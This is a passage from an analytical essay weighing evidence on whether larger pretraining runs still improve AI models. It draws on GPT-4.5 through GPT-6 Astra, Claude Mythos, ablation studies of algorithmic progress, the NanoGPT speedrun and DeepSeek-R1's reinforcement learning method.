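That ceiling applies to standard training, and later experiments partly overcame it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested how well a model could perform with only 200 million training tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, more passes over the data and more parameters eventually worsened performance because the model memorised its text. They fixed this with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, at about 30 times the usual strength. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. They estimated that the combined methods could match the baseline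 with 5.17 times less data. They also distilled the group into a single model an eighth of its size, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Prabhudesai and colleagues changed the training task instead, in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). Their models filled in hidden words scattered through a passage, rather than always predicting the next one. Each pass hides different words, so the model can keep learning from the same passage, and repeated text remained nearly as good as fresh text for about 100 passes. However, these models need more compute before they overtake ordinary ones.

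All of these experiments are tiny. The stock of text is about 1.5 million times larger than the 200 million tokens that Kim's team used, and a method that works for a small model may not work for a huge one. But the experiments suggest that a shortage of text would raise the compute needed for further gains rather than stop them, since averaging, repetition and hidden words all use extra compute to reduce the amount of data needed.

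A different worry is that, by the corrected Chinchilla formula, little loss remains for pretraining to remove. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the whole stock of text is 214 times that. With the corrected exponent, training on all of it would cut the data penalty to about 14% of Chinchilla's. A model with parameters to match would have a reducible loss of about 0.02 nats, compared with Chinchilla's 0.16. More pretraining could therefore lower the loss by little more than 0.14 nats from Chinchilla's level. The formula may well fail so far beyond the models it was fitted to. If it holds, the disagreement about more pretraining is mostly about how much ability models would gain from that reduction.

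### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, in February 2025. Talk of a slowdown had begun the previous November, when The Information reported that OpenAI employees who had tried the model saw a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had made over GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says OpenAI probably intended the model to be GPT-5 but settled for calling it GPT-4.5.

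The scaling law by itself predicts a smaller improvement for GPT-4.5 than for earlier GPTs. OpenAI had usually multiplied training compute by about 100 from one whole-numbered GPT to the next. Under the 2022 exponents, that removes about half of the reducible loss, while the roughly tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 removes 30%.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by tmychow, is the best public test of whether GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Because the releases were so close together, the post assumes that Meta's methods barely changed and that differences in the models' benchmark scores reflect pretraining compute. It extends the resulting line from GPT-4 to ten times as much compute to get an expected score for GPT-4.5, which the model matched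 or beat.

This is evidence against a shortfall, but it isn't very strong. Meta made the smallest two of the eight models partly by distillation from larger ones, so they were better than their own compute would suggest, which flattens the line and makes it easier to beat. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of research than GPT-4. If methods had improved at all in that time, a model with ten times the compute should have been above a line drawn for compute alone, and only reaching it would be slightly disappointing.

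OpenAI seems to have been disappointed with GPT-4.5's coding in particular. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. That fits the third reading of claim (1), in which the loss falls but the useful ability doesn't improve. It fits equally well with Anthropic having post-trained its model better for code, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about pretraining.

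Cost was a much clearer problem. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer interface less than five months after the launch. Chip supply had also constrained the training. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explaining that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to spread the run over several. The expense and difficulty are reasons not to build another such model soon, but GPT-4.5 was roughly as good as predicted, so it isn't evidence that returns from scaling have departed from the predicted trend.

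A curve this flat is also hard to judge from a tenfold increase in compute. The commentator on *How to update if pre-training is dead* prefers to compare GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models from mid-2025 that were pretrained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. After adjusting for the Chinese models' more efficient design and longer training on smaller networks, the commentator estimates that GPT-4.5 still has a compute advantage of 70 to 140 times. A gap that wide should halve the reducible loss. But the Chinese models also had newer post-training, so comparing benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run.

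### GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier whole-numbered GPT had used less than its predecessor, and many people took the apparent drop as confirmation that scaling was over.

Epoch AI explains the shift to new methods by the relative returns from pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. After reasoning training arrived, tripling the post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining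 and the same $2 million on post-training.

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could in the time available, instead of applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Post-training a larger model takes longer and costs more, because the model has to work through all its practice tasks and the developer must run many experiments at that size to find settings that work. It also needs a lot of good practice material, which takes time to write. OpenAI had reason to hurry, because it was losing programmers to Anthropic and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

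Chips were also in short supply. Transformer reports You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have required a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have occupied about half of those GPUs for three months. OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and test new methods.

On Epoch AI's account, returns from pretraining had fallen only relative to those from post-training, which had just begun to offer larger gains for the same compute, and this advantage would be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, after which tripling it would take about as much compute as tripling pretraining. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly said that pretraining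 was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which made its explanation testable.

The explanation comes from people outside OpenAI, and the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks. OpenAI might also have tried a larger pretraining run that failed. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a large pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. If so, an engineering problem at one company may explain part of the pause.

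### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, a week before Sutskever's interview came out. On the day of the release, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. He credited both pretraining and post-training, and added that there were "no walls in sight". Sutskever presumably had reports like this in mind when he mentioned Google's success with pretraining.

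It is good evidence that pretraining could still improve, but much weaker evidence about the effect of larger pretraining runs, because Google didn't disclose the model's size, data or compute. Google charged $12 per million output tokens for ordinary requests, compared with $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests the new model was at most modestly larger. But a company can change its margins, and newer chips make a given model cheaper to run, so the model could still have been much larger. If it was about the same size, the gain came from better data, better methods or longer training. Better methods would support claim (2) without affecting claim (1).

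Benchmarks can't distinguish between these possibilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on the ECI, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, but that score is for the finished model, after its reasoning training. Only Google has the measurements from before post-training.

Sebastian Borgeaud, who led Gemini 3's pretraining and co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, told the podcaster Matt Turck a month later that the field was moving from unlimited data to limited data. So even at the company most publicly confident about pretraining, the person in charge of it thought the practice of adding ever more text was coming to an end. The two statements are compatible if research on data and design was making up for slower growth in the amount of text.

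By then chips were less of an obstacle. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train, or around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total. A company with access to such a site could now train a model with about seven times the compute in the low estimates for GPT-4.5, without splitting the run across sites, if it thought the result would be worthwhile.

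### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic appears to have thought so. In March 2026 it accidentally left a draft announcement in a public data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes the draft, in which Anthropic introduced a tier of models "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", which had been its biggest until then, and warned that the new model was expensive to run. Anthropic announced the model in April as Claude Mythos Preview. The draft is the best evidence that Mythos was larger, because the company wrote it itself, for customers rather than for a debate about scaling.

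The model's price is only a rough guide to how much larger it is than Opus 4.6. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, infers that the model may be about five times the size. But in a mixture-of-experts model, the cost of a token depends mainly on the number of active parameters and the memory each conversation uses, provided that the hardware can hold the whole model. Scarce chips and weak competition also allow a seller to charge more.

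Anthropic's Opus series may show that a model's price can fall sharply without a change in its size. Anthropic launched Opus 4 at $75 per million output tokens in 2025 and was charging $25 for Opus 4.5 by the end of the year. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* argues that the whole series may share one pretrained model, in which case the price fell by two-thirds while the size stayed the same. The post suggests that Opus 4 was slow and expensive because Anthropic had designed it for Amazon chips that were not yet available in large numbers, and that both the price and the quality of its RL improved once they were.

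A reliable figure for the model's size wouldn't be enough to determine its training compute, which also depends on the amount of training text. A model with five times the parameters needs five times the compute if trained on the same text, and 25 times if trained on five times as much. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the Mythos results, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 10^27 FLOP from the total number of chips Anthropic had. The forecast in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses 1.3 × 10^27. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimate what Anthropic could have done with its hardware. Neither figure has been confirmed. If either were, it would refute You's prediction to Transformer that nobody would do a new run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

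Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, so the larger run evidently did not fall short of expectations. Greenblatt expected that larger or better pretraining accounted for much of the gain. Todd also considers an unusually large rise in compute a plausible explanation, and points out that a company can't repeat such a rise at the same rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but Anthropic was ruling out help from AI systems, not comparing ideas with compute. It also called the details of "the advance" too sensitive to publish, which it would be unlikely to do if it had only bought more chips. Most likely the model combined a larger run with an undisclosed improvement, and outsiders can't determine how much each contributed.

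Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos because of the model's increased capabilities, above all its usefulness in cyberattacks. The delay before public release had little to do with the returns from larger pretraining runs. In June, the company released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's head of product management, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), said better safeguards had made this possible. Serving cost may also have contributed to the delay, since the leaked draft described the model as expensive and not yet ready for general release. GPT-4.5 was also large and expensive, and its customers mostly did without it, but Mythos was good enough that Anthropic could charge nearly as much per output token and still had to ration it.

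### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that the training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Since GPT-4.5 was also an OpenAI model, Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 was almost certainly right. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* mistakenly describes 100,000 server racks, which would contain 7.2 million GPUs, but it also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said GPUs.

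The hardware allows a rough estimate of compute. Each GPU of this type can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran for three months at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or up to twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that developers increasingly use. OpenAI has not published the length of the run or its efficiency. It said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it had trained the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same site, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* says GPT-5.5 may already have reached 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, Astra would have to be above that. Around 1 or 2 × 10^27 FLOP seems a fair guess for Astra.

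*Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that, on the tests OpenAI runs during pretraining, Astra improved more over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than Sol had over earlier models. RL could not yet have affected these scores, so Clark's statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger pretraining run no longer brings useful ability. It doesn't show that returns were as high as before, because the scaling law predicts a larger jump if compute rose more for Astra than it had for Sol, and Clark gave no figures for either increase.

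The design changed as well. According to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model is "lightly looped", which normally means that data passes through some layers more than once, so the model does more computation with the same parameters. Earlier OpenAI models also played a large part in supervising the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits big bets on pretraining, RL and alignment, without ranking them.

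Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute range from about 2 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so Astra probably had between two and ten times as much. GPT-4.5 had ten times as much as GPT-4, and users found the difference modest. The increase from GPT-4.5 to Astra was similar or smaller, yet OpenAI's president regards Astra as general AI. Raw pretraining compute can hardly account for most of that improvement. The rest must come from some mix of better pretraining methods, better data, and RL, which itself uses a great deal of compute. Larger pretraining runs could therefore still improve models, which would make claim (1) false, while claim (2) remains open.

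Serving cost was less of a barrier than in 2025. Latent.Space paid at most $50 per million tokens for Astra, a third of GPT-4.5's price for output. Newer server racks connect 72 GPUs closely enough to run a very large model in a single rack, which probably explains part of the price difference. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next. This shows that the company expects more compute to be worthwhile, although it can use those chips for RL and serving customers as well as pretraining.

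### Reading an incomplete record

| Model | Release | Pretraining or total training compute, FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2–6 × 10^26 | Tenfold step over GPT-4; comparison with Chinese models |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's inference |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not disclosed | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 10^27 | Guesses from Anthropic's supply of chips |
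| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 1–2 × 10^27 | Number of GPUs, with assumed duration and speed |

Doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss, so an error of a factor of two in these figures could hide a shortfall of that size. To an outsider, a model that fell 10% short of its prediction would look like one that met it with half the compute, and none of the estimates is precise enough to distinguish the two. A collapse in returns would still be detectable, because no plausible error in the compute could account for a model that was ten times larger and no better.

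A disappointing model may never appear in the record, because its developer can cancel the run or release the model under a more modest name. The developer can also keep the model private and use it to train smaller ones, in which case the run may have been a success that nobody else sees. Epoch AI mentions Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies. Meta announced it during training and never released it. Most companies don't announce unfinished models, so there may be others like it. The missing failures make pretraining look better than it is, by an unknown amount.

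Behemoth also shows why a single failure proves little. A poor result from a big run may reflect the size, the data or the team, and separating these causes requires experiments that vary one at a time. Grok 4 is a similar case. xAI spent heavily on it, but it was not markedly better than its smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had more or less tried to brute-force its way to a result. Others suspected that it lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

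Public databases have the same gaps, since Epoch AI's counts of large models include only those whose compute it can estimate. In those counts, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and extrapolation gives about 30 by the start of 2027. Judging the returns to compute by final runs alone also leaves out most of what companies spend. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 may have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

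The order of events is more informative than any single figure. Anthropic and OpenAI both trained their largest models once they had the hardware, and both reported unusually large gains. Companies would probably not have repeated GPT-4.5 at greater scale if larger runs had permanently stopped being worthwhile in 2024. This favours the explanation based on temporary shortages and cheaper alternatives, at least up to about 10^27 FLOP. The runs planned for 2027 and 2028 will be a harder test, because fresh text may be scarce by then.

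## Experiments that isolate individual training methods

An experiment, unlike a company's training record, can change a model's methods while holding its compute fixed. Experiments are therefore the most direct test of claim (2), that recent gains come more from new methods than from more compute. At least for pretraining, even a university group can afford to train a small model dozens of times.

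A 2024 statistical study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions responsible, and at small scale they could account for a factor of less than 100. The figures below come from the team's November 2026 revision unless otherwise stated.

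### Removing one method at a time

In an ablation, researchers take a complete model, remove one of its methods or swap in an older one, and retrain it from scratch. The method's compute efficiency gain is the factor by which this change raises the compute needed to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 50,000 times smaller than GPT-3. For each variant, they retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

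| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's numbers beforehand (pre-norm) | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
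| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. The team built a 2017-style transformer by reverting the normalisation, word-order encoding, activation function and schedule together. Multiplying the separate results predicts a gain of 3.55 over this older version, but the measured gain was 1.33. The paper compares reverting one component at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7. The gain is small by either method, but its exact size is uncertain.

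### A gain that grows with compute

The largest change in the period was the move from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer has direct access to every earlier token. The team trained both kinds at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 11 million for LSTMs. A transformer needed about 10^15 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, a transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and an LSTM needed 29 times as much. The first version of the paper gave these ratios as 6.3 and 26.

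This makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation. By contrast, the gap between 2017-style and modern transformers hardly changed with scale, and the gap between Adam and SGD hardly changed either.

The reason for the growth is that the two kinds of network follow power laws with different exponents. With C as training compute, the fitted reducible losses are

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

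LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

On logarithmic axes these are straight lines, and the transformer's is steeper. The efficiency gain at compute C is C′/C, where C′ is the compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal and solving for C′ gives

gain = C′/C ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) × C^0.388

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4 because the exponents differ. If they were equal, the lines would be parallel and the gain would be the same at every level of compute.

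| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM, from the fitted lines |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 |
| 3 × 10^16 | 23 |
| 10^18 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 3,200 |
| 10^23 | 7,900 |

The first two values are slightly lower than the reported gains, probably because the published parameters are rounded. Small differences in slope produce large differences by the end of the table. The first version's gains of 6.3 and 26 imply that the gain grows 2.6 times with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching about 14,000 at 10^23 FLOP. The team also took from the literature a further gain of up to 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, which brings the total above 20,000, compared with the published figure of 21,400.

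The team used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget for 2023. The revised total gain at that scale is a factor of 3,360, about half the total in the first version. The individual gains multiply, so their shares of the total have to be calculated from logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
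| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The Chinchilla rebalancing is the switch to increasing parameters and text in equal proportion. Based on its 2020 scaling law, OpenAI had recommended using a tenfold larger compute budget to train a model about 5.5 times bigger on only 1.8 times as much text. This mistake wasted little compute near the budgets OpenAI had tested, but the proportions drifted further from the optimum as budgets grew. The compute saved by rebalancing therefore also depends on scale, although Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the saving stays below a factor of 10 for most budgets up to 10^24 FLOP.

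### Dividing the credit

The transformer dates from 2017 and the Chinchilla correction from 2022, but the measured gain from each kept growing as companies trained larger models. In an extreme case from the paper, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers keeps the same design but is trained with more compute every year. Its efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. A researcher who used the older baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything new.

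This means claim (2) can be true or false depending on whether the extra compute or the new method is counted first. Suppose a lab trains an LSTM with 10^18 FLOP and later a transformer with 10^20. An LSTM would need 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP to match the transformer, according to the fitted lines, so effective compute has grown 54,000 times. If the lab counts the extra compute first, compute contributed a factor of 100 and the transformer a factor of 540. If it counts the switch to transformers first, the transformer contributed a factor of 91 and the extra compute about 600. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 58% of the growth in the first calculation and 41% in the second.

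A narrower version of the claim, limited to pretraining between 2017 and 2023, can be answered, and compute clearly mattered more than new inventions. The methods introduced in those years contributed a factor of about 10 at 2023 budgets, counting the Chinchilla correction, mixture-of-experts designs and small refinements together. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.2 times a year, or more than 5,000 times over the six years. Sutskever's name for the period, the age of scaling, therefore fits, though much of what companies scaled up was a single invention from the age before.

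It also makes the next change of phase hard to detect. An age of research should produce a high measured rate of efficiency gains, but the transformer also produced one while companies simply bought more chips.

Scale-dependent methods are also hard to recognise at small scale. The fitted lines cross near 10^13 FLOP, below which an LSTM would look like the better design. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer's advantage is sixfold, and a researcher with only small computers could not know that it would grow into the thousands. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Sutskever's remark that computers are now big enough to test ideas may therefore hold only for ideas whose benefits appear at small scale. AI systems trying to speed up research without more hardware would face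 the same problem.

### How far the lines can be trusted

All of this depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The transformer runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17, and nobody has trained a huge LSTM to test the extrapolation. Epoch AI calls it heroic to infer from these runs what happens at 10^23 FLOP, and notes that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

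These estimates can be partly checked. The transformer's exponent agrees with an earlier study that found values from 0.092 to 0.106. At 2017 budgets, the lines imply a gain of about 77 times from LSTMs to transformers, compared with 60 in the 2024 statistical study and 20 to 50 in another team's estimate. The extrapolation is therefore of the right order of magnitude over the first few tenfold increases, though it may be high. For the total gain at 2023 budgets, the team's sensitivity analysis gives a range from 485 to 35,860, which is too wide to support any yearly rate. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is better supported. Even if the total were 485, small improvements worth a factor of 2.6 would make up only 15% of it on a logarithmic scale.

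The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because the field has spent years finding good settings for transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. As a precedent, they note that SGD long seemed unable to train transformers well, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap with Adam. They also left out LSTM designs from after 2018. On the other hand, the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably hid some of the transformers' advantage in looking back over a long passage.

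Another objection is that the team tested few methods. The revised total is smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain by a factor of about 6.5. That gap may come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small inventions that nobody has tested. If it all came from small inventions, they and the factor of 2.6 already counted would together make a factor of 17, or 28% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The transformer and Chinchilla would still supply the other 72%.

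The treatment of mixture-of-experts designs is a more serious gap, because the team took a constant 2-fold gain from the literature instead of testing them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely: 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either is right, the team's paper understates the role of scale-dependent methods, and mixture-of-experts is a third large contributor, one that companies adopted widely after the transformer.

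### Racing to train GPT-2

Entrants in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, have tried far more methods than any ablation study has. Since May 2024, they have competed to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 in the least time. They all use the same collection of web text and eight Nvidia H100 processors. Every record comes with its code, so outsiders can see what changed.

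The 77 records set by March 2026 cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31 times. A METR researcher, with help from Anthropic's Claude, sorted the records by where the idea came from (METR, 2026). Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a combined speedup of 6.7 times, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Inventions therefore account for about 14% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. But the first entrants were mostly catching up with published research, and only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

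That early invention was Muon, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting parameters) that the developers of the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later adopted. It shows that a method developed on a very small model can also work on a large one. Most records come from much smaller improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports METR's estimate that a 1% speedup takes roughly 16 hours of human work. Contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

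Gundlach argues in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the contest's 31-fold speedup, achieved in under two years, should be spread over seven, because the contest began from a design close to the original GPT-2 of 2019. This gives an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year with the text and model size held fixed. Nearly all of the gain came from needing fewer operations. Running the operations faster contributed only about 1.1 times over the whole contest, because the starting code was already well optimised.

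Gundlach notes that the ablation paper implies almost the same rate, 1.58 times a year from 2012 to 2023, for a model trained with 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is mostly luck, because the paper's figure includes the move to transformers, which happened before the contest's starting point. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the paper's experiments give a total gain of 2.85 times and the contest's rate gives 6.77 times. Some of the difference may come from inventions the paper missed. Entrants have also tuned their models to a single target for two years, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. But when entrants applied the recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller.

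A second contest has the looser goal of matching the largest GPT-2 model's average score on 22 tests as cheaply as possible. Willison (2026) reproduces an announcement that the cost had fallen from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Part of that drop came from hardware, as Gundlach estimates that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about 11. Excluding hardware, the cost fell by a factor of around 1.8 a year, which still includes the benefit of better training text.

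### Methods since 2023

The ablation paper covers no method introduced after 2023, so it can't show whether an age of research has begun since. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as mostly a period of scaling up model size and data, and suggests that real algorithmic changes then began to contribute more. Its examples are RL, Muon and DeepSeek's more compact attention design.

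*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's site in 2026, extends the test for ordinary pretraining by comparing seven published recipes, one for each year from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. It uses the same text for each recipe and up to 10^19 FLOP, and measures capability with ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of changes to the model and its training procedure improved compute efficiency by 3.7 times, or 1.24 times a year, and better text gave a considerably larger gain. The yearly rate is close to the 1.3 that Gundlach's experiments imply for 2019 to 2023, so the results show no sign of a surge in pretraining methods. But open recipes may lag behind companies' private ones, and OLMo-2 does not use a mixture of experts.

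The write-up also warns against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Large training runs tend to break down because the adjustments to the parameters explode or vanish, or because the chips run out of memory, and much of the research went into preventing this. A method may produce no measurable gain on eight processors, yet a run on 100,000 would be impossible without it. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about several of the methods they tested, including RMSNorm and the learning-rate schedules. Compute efficiency gains measured on small models therefore understate the value of such methods.

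None of these experiments includes post-training, the stage where claim (2) is most likely to hold. If Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for the first reasoning models is right, reasoning training gained more in about a year than the recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 did in six. Its benefit may also depend on scale, because a model too weak to succeed at any of its practice tasks has nothing to learn from. Forethought thinks RL's benefits probably grow with scale, but nobody has measured the relationship as Gundlach's team did for the transformer. This is hard partly because RL matters most for how well models handle unfamiliar kinds of task, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

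## Experiments on reasoning training and test-time compute

The strongest candidate for a breakthrough since 2023 is the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, including its parameters, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which is still the best public account of how the technique works.

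### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. For a first version, R1-Zero, the company skipped instruction tuning and went straight to RL on mathematics, programming and logic. Each training step used 32 questions:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each question. A template tells it to reason first and answer afterwards, but not how to reason.
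2. A program scores every attempt by comparing the answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. It also gives credit for the right format.
3. The training procedure works out each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation of the 16 scores.
4. An update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage slightly more likely and those in the other attempts less likely. Limits on each update stop the model from changing too much at once.

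Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes have a larger effect. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions of suitable difficulty and a pretrained model good enough to answer some of them by luck.

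The procedure is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older standard, PPO, also trains a value function of the kind Sutskever expects to help. This value function is a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek left it out to save memory and computation, and still got dramatic results.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Although DeepSeek did not reward length, the attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, so some of the improvement evidently came from allowing longer attempts.

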